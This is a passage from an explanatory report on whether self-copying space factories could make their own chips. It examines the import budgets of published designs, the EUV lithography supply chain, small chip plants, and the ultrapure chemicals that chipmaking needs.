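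Metzger and colleagues run the model at two speeds, with a new generation every two years. In the fast version, the machines build as much as they can. The industry reaches 40,000 tons and has as many as 100,000 robots, after a total of 41 tons is landed from Earth. In the slow version, the machines work at half their capacity. The industry reaches 156 tons and has 60 robots, after 12 tons is landed from Earth.

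The slow version needs less from Earth because the industry stays at around 100 tons until it can make its own chips. Most of its growth therefore happens after imports have stopped. According to the paper, this takes about eight years longer, which seems worthwhile for landing less than a third of the mass, particularly if the first machines turn out to need changes.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar path for an industry that AI systems run. It imports high-value parts from Earth during a long start-up period and depends on them less as it makes more of its own inputs. Total imports can still grow while their share falls, because an industry that doubles in size has to halve its import share to keep the total constant. In Metzger's targets, the imported share of electronics falls from 10% to 5% between the third and fourth generations, so electronics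 imports grow if the industry more than doubles.

The masses of the first set come from a list of machines, and Metzger and colleagues based several of them on lunar equipment that they and others had tested in the field. The later generations are mostly the same set multiplied by the factors in the last column. The percentages for electronics, which bring the imports to zero, are targets, so full closure is an assumption of the model. The paper budgets 80 tons of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories, more than ten times the mass of the first landing, but gives no mass for the chip-making machines inside them.

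The results also depend heavily on how fast the machines work. The model's main cases assume that each printer produces 0.5 kg of parts per hour, while commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg. With such printers, a generation could take up to ten years to build the next one. The paper suggests casting identical parts in printed moulds instead, which is probably the better method anyway. If robots assembled parts three times more slowly, the total landed mass would rise to about 83 tons, because the industry would need more robots while it was still importing them from Earth.

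In his later paper, Metzger calls the model simplistic and says it was meant to motivate a larger study, which nobody had funded. He also restates its fast version as 42 tons landed and up to 100,000 tons of assets, although the original gives 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. He puts the resulting saving at more than 20,000 to one. His own figures give about 2,400 to one, and the original ones give just under 1,000 to one. That is still an enormous saving, but the discrepancies show that large numbers in this literature need careful treatment.

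### Taking the imports along

A spacecraft among the asteroids cannot easily wait for deliveries, so it has to carry its vitamin parts from the start. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a probe of less than 100 kg that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble copies of itself with a robotic arm. They sorted its components into those it should bring and those it could build:

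| Module | Brought from Earth | Built from asteroid material |
|---|---|---|
| Control and communication | Computers, chips, sensors, radios | Structures, connectors, antennas, amplifiers |
| Power | Solar cells, electronics | Frames for the solar panels, connectors |
| Printing | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of motors, any lasers and optics | Mechanical parts |
| Mining | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of motors | Mechanical parts |
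| Propulsion | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of motors, any lasers and optics | Mechanical parts |

The split is due to the size of the tools. The chosen printer weighs 5 kg and runs on 50 watts. It shapes a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder, which the probe then heats to burn off the binder and fuse the metal. Machines that print solar cells or electronics weigh more than 100 kg, so the probe would have to copy something heavier than itself. Even the simple printer constrains the probe's route, because the metal powder comes from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones.

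Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate roughly 70% of its mass, building 47 kg and bringing the other 23 kg. Theirs is the only closure figure among these later designs that comes with both a parts list and a mass budget, but the list and the budget do not quite match. The 47 kg seems to consist of the entire mining module (40 kg) and printing module (5 kg), plus about 2 kg of structure, but the parts list shows the circuits, cables and electrical parts in those modules coming from Earth. If these parts made up a fifth of the two modules' mass, closure would fall from 67% to 54%. The mass budget also appears to leave out the 18 square metres of solar panels.

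Almost everything the probe builds is equipment for building more probes. An ordinary probe without the mining and printing modules would weigh about 25 kg, while each copy uses 23 kg of parts from Earth. Replication therefore saves only about 2 kg of launch mass per copy, and it would take about two dozen probes to make up for the extra weight of the first one. Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at roughly a dozen, but by either estimate the saving is much smaller than 70% closure would suggest.

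*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) uses the same strategy on a far larger scale. A single rocket would bring a base station, four spider-like robots and several thousand circuit boards to an asteroid. The robots would build the bodies of new robots from local material and insert the boards. In Jensen's simulation, 3,000 robots and more than 23,500 other machines turn the asteroid into the frame of a space station almost five kilometres across within 12 years.

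Only the robots and the base station in this design have microprocessors. The other machines, nearly nine out of ten, need no electronics. They use technology from the 18th and 19th centuries and follow simple mechanical programs, so their number can grow without using up any circuit boards.

Jensen claims "near 100% closure", but he counts the initial seed together with the asteroid's materials. The boards in that seed are still imports, supplied in advance. Going from four robots to 3,000 takes between nine and ten doublings, and growth stops when the last board is installed. This is adequate for a single construction project, where a known limit on the number of robots may even be welcome. It is little guide to an industry that has to continue for centuries, since each board that fails reduces the stock.

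### Avoiding the difficult parts

Other designers have tried to make the imports unnecessary by choosing simpler materials and machines. In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed colonies of machines, called auxons, whose inputs would be desert soil, air and sunlight. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they had been thinking about turning carbon dioxide into solid rock and realised that nobody could afford to buy enough machinery, so the machines would have to make more machines.

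In Lackner and Wendt's design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, robots 10 to 30 cm long dig up topsoil, carry it to electric ovens, shape the products into parts and assemble them. The robots run on an electrified ceramic track, and their number doubles every three to six months. The ovens work at up to 2,300 °C and separate the ten most common elements in the soil. The process uses only chemicals made of those ten elements, so Lackner and Wendt showed a limited kind of closure for materials processing.

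They did not show closure for the machines. They gave the composition of the soil but not that of the robots, ovens, sensors or chip plant, so there is no closure ratio to check. The omission matters because even small imports would add up at the size they had in mind. *Discover* mentions a system covering a million square kilometres, which would need 100 billion robots at one per ten square metres. If each robot contained one gram of imported chips, the system would need 100,000 tons of them.

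Simpler machines usually weigh more. Shubov compares two one-megawatt engines for a power station. A turbine driven by potassium vapour weighs four to five tons and would have to come from Earth. A Stirling engine, in which an outside source heats a sealed gas, weighs 18 to 30 tons but is much easier to manufacture. A factory with plenty of metal should probably choose the Stirling engine, which also converts more of the heat into power. The choice is much harder for computers, because the simple alternative may be millions of times larger.

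Ellery's designs nevertheless try to replace chips with simpler electronics and to use a few materials made from common minerals. Vacuum tubes are an obvious candidate because they need metal electrodes, an insulator and a vacuum, and the Moon already has a vacuum. A tube can switch a motor or amplify a sensor's signal, so tubes could replace many small imported parts.

Vacuum tubes would be too heavy for a large memory. A basic memory circuit uses two tubes per bit, so at one gram per tube the NASA seed's 272 billion bits would weigh 544,000 tons. Freitas and Merkle say that descriptions of self-replicating systems often need fewer than a million bits, which would take less than two tons of tubes. But a million bits holds only about 125,000 characters of text. In a factory with a thousand kinds of part, that is 125 characters to describe each kind, with nothing left for assembly instructions.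 A chip-free factory would therefore need another kind of memory, such as magnetic storage, or control from Earth.

The short list of materials raises similar difficulties. Ellery (2020) argues in *Sustainable in-situ resource utilization on the moon* that basing lunar industry on mined water is unnecessary and unsustainable. Metzger and colleagues rely on polar ice, but they also call it a limited resource and want to move the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible. Ellery's alternative includes the Metalysis FFC process, which turns metal oxides into metal in a bath of molten salt, usually calcium chloride. Chlorine is scarce in lunar soil. The process does not use up the salt, so a careful operator might need to import it only once, but replacing any losses would require another shipment from Earth or a lot of digging.

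*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) builds on Ellery's designs and concludes that adding material from asteroids to lunar minerals permits "full physical closure". This appears to mean that the factory would have the right materials, which leaves open whether it could make every part or make them fast enough. The paper recommends nuclear fission for power, with fuel from the Moon, on the grounds that closure favours simplicity over sophistication. A reactor would keep running through the lunar night.

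Borgue and Hein rejected fission for their probe, partly because asteroids contain so little uranium and enriching it takes additional equipment. The Moon is a better source, but they give its average uranium content as about two parts per million. Getting one ton of uranium would therefore mean mining at least 500,000 tons of average soil, more than a hundred times what the NASA team budgeted for an entire 100-ton factory. Unless the factory sits on a much richer deposit, the fuel is a strong candidate for import.

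## Chip plants and lithography machines

Nearly every design for a self-copying factory either imports its chips or leaves the machines that make them out of the mass budget. Chips weigh almost nothing, but it is hard to make the machines that produce them and the equipment needed to build those machines.

### From wafer to chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 mm across in large plants. Machines build up the circuits on it one layer at a time. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes seven steps that a plant repeats for every layer, from deposition to the removal of the resist. The table also includes the steps before and after these.

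| Step | What happens | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Molten silicon solidifies into a single crystal, which saws cut into discs | Crystal puller, wire saw, polisher |
| Deposition | A thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor forms on the wafer | Deposition chamber, furnace |
| Resist coating | A light-sensitive layer, the photoresist, spreads over the film | Spin coater |
| Lithography | Light projects the circuit pattern onto the resist | Lithography machine |
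| Baking and developing | Heat and a developer fix the pattern in the resist | Hot plate, developer |
| Etching | Reactive gases remove the film wherever the resist has left it bare | Plasma etcher |
| Doping | A beam of ions enters the silicon and changes how it conducts | Ion implanter |
| Resist removal | Plasma or chemicals strip off the remaining resist | Stripper |
| Inspection | Light and electron beams check the alignment and find defects | Optical measuring system, electron-beam system |
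| Packaging | A saw separates the chips, and each gets contacts and a housing | Dicing saw, bonder, tester |

A wafer can spend up to six months in the plant and go through hundreds of steps. The plant needs at least ten classes of machine, and they cannot replace one another. An etcher, for example, cannot print a pattern. In a mechanical workshop, by contrast, a milling machine can often cut a part from a solid block if the casting equipment is missing.

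### Inside an EUV machine

The most advanced lithography machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes them, although a Chinese programme is trying to build one. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion shows why chipmakers want such light:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). With an aperture of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, the smallest feature is 13 nm, the resolution that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists for the standard NXE machines. The newer EXE machines, also called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and reach 8 nm.

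The short wavelength makes the rest of the machine difficult to build. According to ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, air and glass absorb EUV light, so the optics have to work in a vacuum and consist only of mirrors.

To produce EUV light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second, according to ASML. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits the light. TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* gives a rate of 50,000 droplets per second. At that speed, the droplets are 1.4 mm apart. A collector mirror reflects the light onward.

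The illumination system then shapes the light and directs it onto the mask, a plate that carries the pattern. The projection optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The light bounces off about eleven surfaces, each of which reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it, according to a 2026 newsletter by Winston. At most about 2% of the light (0.7¹¹) therefore reaches the wafer, which is partly why the laser has to be so powerful.

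The wafer lies on a stage that floats on magnets and moves it to almost a hundred positions. ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* states that the stages accelerate at up to 7 g and that sensors measure their position 20,000 times per second, to within 60 picometres (0.06 nanometres). That is smaller than a silicon atom. Electronics have to turn each measurement into a correction before the next one arrives. Software also uses data from the inspection machines to adjust the exposure of each chip.

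The manufacturers and the trade press give these masses and part counts, most of them rounded or "more than":

| Component | Mass (tons) | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Illumination system, standard | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| Projection optics, standard | 2 | 20,000 |
| Illumination system, High-NA | 6 | 25,000 |
| Projection optics, High-NA | 12 | 40,000 |
| New drive laser from TRUMPF | 20 | 450,000 |
| Whole machine, standard | 180 | 100,000 |
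| Whole machine, High-NA | 150 | not given |

The optics figures come from ZEISS, including a 2025 press release and workshop slides (ZEISS, 2024). Photonics Online (2025) gives the laser figures, and Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) gives the figures for the whole standard machine. The High-NA total comes from an ASML spokesperson quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*.

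These numbers are inconsistent. The laser for ASML's next generation of machines is listed with more than four times as many parts as an entire standard machine, including its laser. WIoT Group's total is 100,000 "parts and modules", so a supplier's module probably counts as one item there and as thousands of parts in the supplier's own brochure. Suppliers' figures also vary. In a ZEISS talk, Reimann (2023) gives about 10 tons and 44,000 parts for the High-NA illumination system.

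The mass figures have a similar problem. A High-NA machine appears to weigh less than a standard one (150 tons against 180), although its optics are about five times as heavy. The 180-ton figure may include the drive laser and other equipment that stands apart from the main machine, while the 150-ton figure may not. Any closure ratio for an EUV machine would depend on what counts as part of the machine, so the parts count in particular is almost useless for calculating one.

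Assembly is another input. The first High-NA system came in 250 crates, and 250 engineers took six months to install it. If all of them worked full time, installation took 125 person-years of skilled labour, not counting the work of making the modules.

### The suppliers and the mirrors

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, including 48 EUV machines (44 NXE and 4 EXE), according to its *Financial performance* for that year. The company has 5,100 suppliers across its whole business. In 2016, when ASML was much smaller, DHL put the number of suppliers that provided most of the components for ASML's machines at 600.

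ASML buys about 80% of its bill of materials from suppliers, which is a more useful figure for closure. If the figure measures cost, ASML makes about 20% of its products by value. But like the 90% in the Convair study, this covers only the product, not the cranes, clean rooms and test equipment that ASML uses to build it.

ASML can buy some parts from only one supplier. ZEISS's semiconductor division is the sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML writes that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if this supply stopped for long. Winston writes that each of the hardest parts has a single qualified supplier. ASML acknowledges this general pattern and attributes it to cost, since a second supplier of such specialised components would rarely be worthwhile. According to Silicon Canals,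 ASML reduced one dependency in 2013 by buying Cymer, which makes light sources. The purchase brought production of the light source into the company but did not make it easier to build.

ZEISS cannot make the mirrors with ordinary optical tools. Kaiser (2019) gives the example of a mirror 450 mm wide with a surface error of 50 picometres. If the mirror were as large as Germany, the error would be a bump of 0.1 mm. Reimann lists the main methods as computer-controlled polishing, surface measurement, and ion beam figuring, which removes material with a beam of charged atoms. Graeupner's slides *High-NA EUV optics* (2021) show that ZEISS repeatedly polishes and measures the same mirror. For High-NA mirrors, which weigh several hundred kilograms, this takes months.

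A coating of up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, then makes the surface reflective. Each layer reflects only about 1% of the light, but the reflections add up if the spacing is right. Kaiser gives a tolerance of 0.2% for the layer thickness. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, so its average thickness must be correct to about 14 picometres, a small fraction of an atom's width.

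Reimann shows a 50-ton vacuum chamber and 70 tons of equipment for measuring mirrors. Together they weigh almost as much as a High-NA machine, and polishers use them only to find where to polish the mirrors next.

The supply chain extends beyond ZEISS. An interferometer, which measures a surface by comparing light waves, needs a laser, a camera chip and a reference surface. The ion beam needs pumps and power electronics. To develop EUV machines, ASML formed a consortium in 1998 with ZEISS and the synchrotron supplier Oxford Instruments, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. It also worked with other partners, including Germany's national metrology institute. Anyone listing the inputs to one mirror therefore has to decide whether to include a particle accelerator and a national laboratory.

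### Chips that need chips

Every branch of this chain depends on chips, because the precise machines that make and measure things run on them, including old machines. ASML introduced the PAS 5500, a lithography machine, in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those it sold are still working. Their electronics are obsolete, so ASML has a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. Its engineers redesign circuits, recover lost documentation and take old components apart to find out how they work. Some of the people who understood the machines have retired. A chip plant can therefore stop because it lacks a chip that nobody makes any more, and a factory that relied on old technology would have to keep making the old parts too.

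The first chipmakers used machines that contained no chips. In the 1960s, draughtsmen cut an enlarged circuit pattern into sheets of red film by hand. A camera reduced the pattern to the size of a chip and printed it on a glass mask. An operator lined up the mask with the wafer under a microscope and exposed the resist with a mercury lamp. Simple controllers ran the furnaces. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, still began as hand-cut film. Its features were about 10 micrometres (10,000 nm) wide, large enough to see clearly under an ordinary microscope.

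Early chips went into better lithography machines, which made finer chips, and so on. Each machine needs only chips that an earlier machine could make, so the loop has a beginning. Shrinking the smallest printed features from 10 micrometres to 13 nanometres took nearly ten halvings and about half a century.

Cruder tools can also make precise parts. A classic example is the three-plate method, which Joseph Whitworth made famous in the 19th century. A worker can make flat metal plates without a flat surface to start from, by rubbing three plates together in pairs and scraping away the high spots. Two plates can fit each other perfectly and still be curved, with one bulging where the other is hollow, but if all three pairs fit, all three plates must be flat. Repeatedly measuring and polishing a mirror follows a related principle, since the polishing tool can be less accurate than the mirror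 as long as the measurements show what to correct.

History therefore shows that industry can start making chips without already having any. It is much weaker evidence that a small factory could do so, because the early chipmakers bought their lamps, microscopes, cameras and chemicals from an existing industrial economy. A lunar factory that followed Metzger's path from crude machines to modern ones would also have to produce everything else that economy supplied. A shorter route is to bring a stock of chips to run the first chip plant.

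### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Freitas and Merkle quantify Friedman's remark about tons of equipment and ounces of chips. They estimate that a chip-making machine has about 35,000 times the mass of its product and needs 24 days to make its own mass in chips.

Freitas and Merkle's ratio is a unit conversion and doesn't come from a real machine. They divide "several tons" by "several ounces", and a metric ton is 35,274 ounces of 28.35 g each. If the equipment weighed 20 tons and contained two ounces of chips, the ratio would be ten times as high.

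The 24-day figure assumes a rate of one chip per minute, since 35,000 minutes is a little over 24 days. For 35,000 chips to weigh a ton, each must weigh about an ounce. A bare one-square-centimetre chip cut from a standard wafer 0.775 mm thick weighs about 0.18 g. At one chip per minute, a one-ton machine would need about ten and a half years to make its own weight in such chips.

Copying a one-ton machine does not take a ton of chips, so neither time shows how long a copy would take. If the machine contains one ounce of chips, that is about 157 bare chips, which it can make in less than three hours. But it cannot make any of its other parts, such as castings, lenses and pumps, at any speed. The obstacle is therefore qualitative closure, the ability to make every kind of part the machine needs.

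Current figures lead to the same conclusion. ASML's standard EUV machine exposes 220 wafers per hour, and a 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g, so the machine processes 28 kg of silicon per hour. At that rate, exposing 180 tons of silicon once takes about nine months. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, it takes almost 15 years. No maker states how many chips an EUV machine contains, but even 10 kg of chips would equal only 78 wafers, which the machine could expose 20 times each in about seven hours.

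Friedman himself concluded that chips are a poor choice for local production "at least early in the evolution" of a self-replicating system. The mass of the imports supports him. Suppose each copy of a 100-ton lunar factory needs 10 kg of chips. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies, which need about 10 tons of chips from Earth. An EUV lithography machine weighs as much as the chips for 18,000 copies. Importing chips would therefore take less launch mass than importing a chip plant until the fifteenth doubling, even if the lithography machine were the only equipment the plant needed.

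Chip plants are also built at a large scale. DIGITIMES Asia reported in February 2026 that Rapidus, a Japanese company, plans to start making 2 nm-class chips in the second half of fiscal 2027 with 6,000 wafers a month, and to reach about 25,000 a month within a year. At 128 g each, 25,000 wafers weigh 3.2 tons. If all of them yielded usable chips, one month's output would supply 320 lunar factories with 10 kg of chips each. A single factory that needs chips for one copy every two years would use almost none of the plant's capacity, but would still have to build and maintain the whole plant. This burden shrinks as the industry grows, because thousands of factories can share one plant.

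### Older and coarser chips

A factory that accepts larger circuits can use much simpler lithography. The Rayleigh criterion shows how much larger the smallest features would be. The table uses typical apertures and a k₁ of 0.32 throughout, although older plants often had a higher k₁ and printed coarser features. The last column shows how much area the same circuit would need if everything in it scaled with the smallest feature.

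| Light source | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | Smallest feature (nm) | Area of the same circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp | 365 | 0.60 | 195 | 221 |
| Krypton fluoride laser | 248 | 0.80 | 99 | 57 |
| Argon fluoride laser | 193 | 0.93 | 66 | 26 |
| Argon fluoride laser, through water | 193 | 1.35 | 46 | 12 |
| Tin plasma, standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 | 1 |

A mercury lamp replaces the tin droplets and the drive laser, which alone weighs almost three times as much as the NASA study's entire chip-making unit. The optics can be glass lenses in air. But a circuit takes up about 220 times the area and uses more power. These drawbacks are modest compared with those of vacuum tubes, which would have made the 1980 lunar seed's memory weigh 544,000 tons.

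The same memory of 272 billion bits would be quite small even if its smallest features were 195 nm wide. A cell in a conventional memory chip covers about eight squares of that width, or 0.3 square micrometres, so the cells would cover about 830 square centimetres, slightly more than one 300 mm wafer. Wiring, control circuits and defects might double or triple that area. The seed would therefore not need EUV chips, at least for its memory.

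Older chips are also good enough for much of today's electronics. ASML writes that its PAS 5500 machines produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones, presumably by number. The company still develops new mercury-lamp machines and shipped one for advanced packaging in 2025.

With simpler lithography, the factory would not have to make the hardest machine in the chain, but it would still have to make the other nine classes. Etchers, implanters and deposition chambers would still need vacuum pumps, and the plant would still need pure gases, resists and quartz.

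### How small a chip plant can be

Japan's Minimal Fab is a serious attempt to shrink the entire plant. *Minimal Fab*, by the Japanese public research institute AIST, describes a row of small, standardised tools that need no clean room and process wafers half an inch wide. AIST claims that this cuts manufacturing costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million. A large plant processing more than 100,000 wafers a month cost up to $10 billion at the time.

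The Minimal Fab is cheap to build because it makes very little, but it costs more than a big plant per unit of wafer area produced. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* gives the exact diameter of the small wafers as 12.5 mm, so a 300 mm wafer has 576 times the area. If the small plant exposes one wafer a minute, day and night, and each wafer needs ten exposures, it finishes 4,320 wafers a month, which have the same total area as 7.5 large ones. The investment is then roughly $770,000 for each large wafer's worth of monthly output, against $100,000 in the big plant.

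A self-copying factory may need very little chip-making capacity. In the 1980s, when features were about one micrometre wide, a memory cell took up around 25 square micrometres. At that size, the lunar seed's memory would cover 68,000 square centimetres, or about 55,000 of the small wafers. The plant in the example would need about 13 months to make them, not counting defects. The seed had two calendar years to copy itself, so even throughput closure looks possible.

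Defects need not rule this out, provided the chips are small. In the simplest model, a chip works if no defect happens to land on it:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

If a process leaves ten defects per square centimetre, only 0.005% of chips measuring one square centimetre will work, compared with 90% of chips measuring one square millimetre. A crude plant should therefore make many small chips and connect them, although this requires more packaging work.

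The Minimal Fab has made working circuits. Yokogawa's *Minimal Fab Solution* reports that the company used the tools in 2021 to make a prototype of a small integrated circuit for Japan's space agency, with a process developed by AIST. Yokogawa markets the system for prototypes, training and small production runs. Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* reports that the Japanese government revived the technology in 2024 to teach people how to make chips. These uses require much less output than supplying an industry would. SemiMedia reports that 140 Japanese companies and organisations developed the system. The plant fits in a room, but it relies on outside suppliers and cannot make another set of its own tools.

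Amateurs have made chips in even smaller facilities. In 2021, Sam Zeloof made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage in New Jersey. Their features were about 10 micrometres wide, as in Intel's first microprocessor. He used second-hand equipment and bought wafers on which a commercial plant had already deposited the first films. University laboratories can make much finer devices, but they too buy their wafers, gases and most of their machines. These projects show that one skilled person can carry out most of the steps, which suggests that a chip plant could be small, but they are little evidence that it could make its own inputs.

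Other kinds of lithography can make fine features without EUV light. An electron-beam writer draws the pattern directly into the resist and can produce lines around 10 nm wide without a mask, but it is slow. The writing time is the charge required per unit area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam current. With a typical 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of one nanoampere, writing a single layer over a whole 300 mm wafer would take more than two years, compared with 16 seconds on an EUV machine. The same beam could cover a 12.5 mm wafer in about 34 hours, which is acceptable for a few special chips but far too slow for 55,000 wafers. More current or many parallel beams would help, but they also make the machine more complex.

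Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned mould into the resist. Canon launched such a machine in 2023 and gives its smallest line width as 14 nm, close to that of standard EUV. The machine needs neither a plasma source nor EUV mirrors, but the mould has to contain every detail at full size, so an electron beam must first write the pattern. This could suit a small factory, because the slow beam has to write each pattern only once and the press can then repeat it. The factory would still need an electron-beam writer, which also contains precise electronics, and would have to replace the moulds as they wear out.

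## Ultrapure chemicals and rare materials

A chip plant that could copy all of its machines would still need a steady supply of wafers, acids, resists and gases. Most of these come from ordinary raw materials such as quartz, air and crude oil, but they must be almost free of impurities, which suppliers measure in parts per billion (ppb) or parts per trillion (ppt). One ppb is like a drop of ink in 50,000 litres of water, and one ppt is like a drop in 20 Olympic swimming pools.

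### What one part per billion does

Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding tiny amounts of other elements. A typical wafer contains about one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, or 20 parts per billion (ppb). Phosphorus has the opposite electrical effect, so 20 ppb of stray phosphorus would cancel the boron. To keep that loss below 1%, chipmakers need silicon with less than 0.2 ppb of phosphorus.

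Liquids have to be even purer, because a wafer meets so many of them. Suppose a cleaning acid as dense as water contains 1 ppb of iron by mass. A film 10 micrometres thick dries on the wafer and leaves all of its iron behind. Each square centimetre held a milligram of acid, so the iron left on it is:

0.001 g × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹² g, or about 11 billion atoms

Cleaning a wafer once in acid that contains one part per billion of iron can leave about ten billion iron atoms on each square centimetre, or roughly one for every transistor on an advanced chip. When the wafer is next heated, the iron can spread into the silicon and make transistors leak current. Typical limits are around this level or lower, so a single cleaning would use up the whole allowance. If the wafer goes through 100 such steps, the acid can contain only about 10 parts per trillion of iron, roughly what the strictest commercial grades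 permit for each metal.

The example overstates iron contamination, since plants rinse their wafers and spin most of the liquid off. It may understate copper contamination, because copper dissolved in hydrofluoric acid plates onto bare silicon. A wafer in a bath can therefore collect more copper than a thin film of the liquid contains.

### From raw material to chip plant

The table shows the main purification steps for three inputs. A mass spectrometer here means an instrument that turns a sample into charged atoms and counts them by mass.

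| Input and step | Purification process | Equipment | Measuring instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon: crude metal | Carbon removes the oxygen from quartz at about 2,000 °C | Electric arc furnace | X-ray spectrometer |
| Silicon: trichlorosilane | Hydrogen chloride turns the metal into a liquid, which the plant distils | Reactor, distillation columns | Gas chromatograph, mass spectrometer |
| Silicon: polysilicon | Pure silicon settles out of the vapour onto hot rods | Siemens reactor | Infrared spectrometer, mass spectrometer |
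| Silicon: crystal | Most metals stay in the melt as the crystal grows | Crystal puller, quartz crucible | Resistance probe, infrared spectrometer |
| Silicon: wafer | Polishing and washing clean the surface | Saws, polishers, baths | Laser particle scanner, X-ray spectrometer |
| Hydrofluoric acid: crude gas | Sulphuric acid releases it from the mineral fluorspar | Rotating kiln | Chemical titration |
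| Hydrofluoric acid: pure gas | Oxidation fixes the arsenic, then distillation leaves it behind | Distillation columns | Mass spectrometer |
| Hydrofluoric acid: finished acid | Ultrapure water absorbs the gas, and membranes catch particles | Absorber, filters, plastic-lined tanks | Mass spectrometer, particle counter |
| Photoresist: ingredients | Distillation or repeated crystallisation | Vacuum columns, crystallisers | Gas and liquid chromatographs |
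| Photoresist: polymer | Precipitation removes leftover ingredients and short chains | Reactor, centrifuge | Chromatograph that sorts molecules by size |
| Photoresist: finished resist | Resins capture metals, and membranes catch particles | Resin columns, filters | Mass spectrometer, particle counter |
| Photoresist: acceptance | Trial exposure of a wafer | Lithography machine | Electron microscope |

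Much of silicon's purification happens by distilling trichlorosilane, which boils at about 32 °C. Boron trichloride boils at 13 °C and phosphorus trichloride at 76 °C, so tall columns can separate them from it. This has to happen before the crystal is grown, because crystal growth removes some elements much better than others. The crystal takes up iron at only about eight millionths of its concentration in the melt, so 1,000 ppb in the melt becomes less than 0.01 ppb in the first part of the crystal. But boron enters at about 80% of its concentration in the melt, so almost all of it stays.

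The crucible can contaminate the purified silicon, because it is made of fused quartz, which slowly dissolves in molten silicon. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) gives an impurity limit of 100 parts per million for high-purity quartz and 10 for the best grades. Suppose 200 kg of silicon dissolves 1 kg of the best quartz. The crucible then adds up to 10 mg of impurities, or 50 parts per billion, to silicon that may have started with less than 1 part per billion. Crucibles also wear out after one or a few crystals, so wafer makers need a continuous supply.

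The purest natural quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies extract it from rock also mined for feldspar and mica. According to Goodin, the companies crush, scrub and sort the rock, then treat it physically, chemically and with heat. Chemical treatment of such quartz generally uses hydrofluoric acid, so the silicon supply chain depends on the acid long before a wafer reaches the chip plant.

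In April 2025, China announced more than 35 million tons of quartz reserves. In the first tests, the quartz was reportedly 99.995 to 99.998% pure, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. In the crucible example, the Chinese quartz would add 100 to 250 ppb. Factories can also grow quartz crystals, but Goodin puts their price at about $200 per kilogram, while mined high-purity quartz costs at most $12. Burning silicon tetrachloride, a by-product of polysilicon plants, also produces very pure silica. A self-sufficient factory could therefore probably manage without a special mine, although it would need more equipment.

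Hydrofluoric acid is hard to purify because arsenic forms a volatile fluoride that can evaporate with the acid during distillation. Producers add an oxidiser, which turns the arsenic into a compound that does not evaporate. The carbon-steel vessels that the NASA team chose for this acid would shed too much iron for a chip plant, and the acid would dissolve glass. Suppliers use fluoropolymers, which are plastics made from hydrofluoric acid. Crude acid from a steel vessel is good enough for making these plastics, so production can start without fluoropolymer equipment.

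Photoresist for most modern chips consists of a polymer, a solvent and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. During baking, each acid molecule triggers many reactions that make the exposed polymer soluble. A few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralise enough acid to spoil the pattern, so the plant has to purify its air as well. Chemical analysis cannot fully predict how fine a pattern a resist will print. Resist makers therefore need a lithography machine, or a customer who has one, to test new resists, which makes it hard to develop them without the chip industry.

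### Detecting what has to be removed

A plant must be able to measure impurities to control them. The standard instrument for metals is a mass spectrometer that uses an argon plasma, several thousand degrees hot, to break the sample into charged atoms. Iron is hard to measure this way because its most common isotope has a mass of 56, the same as an argon atom (40) joined to an oxygen atom (16). The instrument therefore needs an extra chamber to break up or filter out these pairs, in addition to its vacuum pumps, detectors and chips.

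To detect 10 ppt of iron in an acid, the laboratory also needs a comparison sample of the acid with far less iron than that, as well as containers and air that add no iron. Purifying that sample would seem to require an even better measurement, and so on without end.

A chemist can purify acid by warming it below its boiling point, so that it evaporates without throwing up droplets that carry metal, and collecting the vapour on a cold surface. Repeating this gives very pure acid in small amounts. To measure its purity, the chemist can evaporate 100 g down to 1 g, which raises 10 ppt of metal to 1 ppb, a level that a less sensitive instrument can detect. The result can be accurate, but each measurement takes longer, so a factory can test fewer batches.

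### Grams from industries that handle millions of tons

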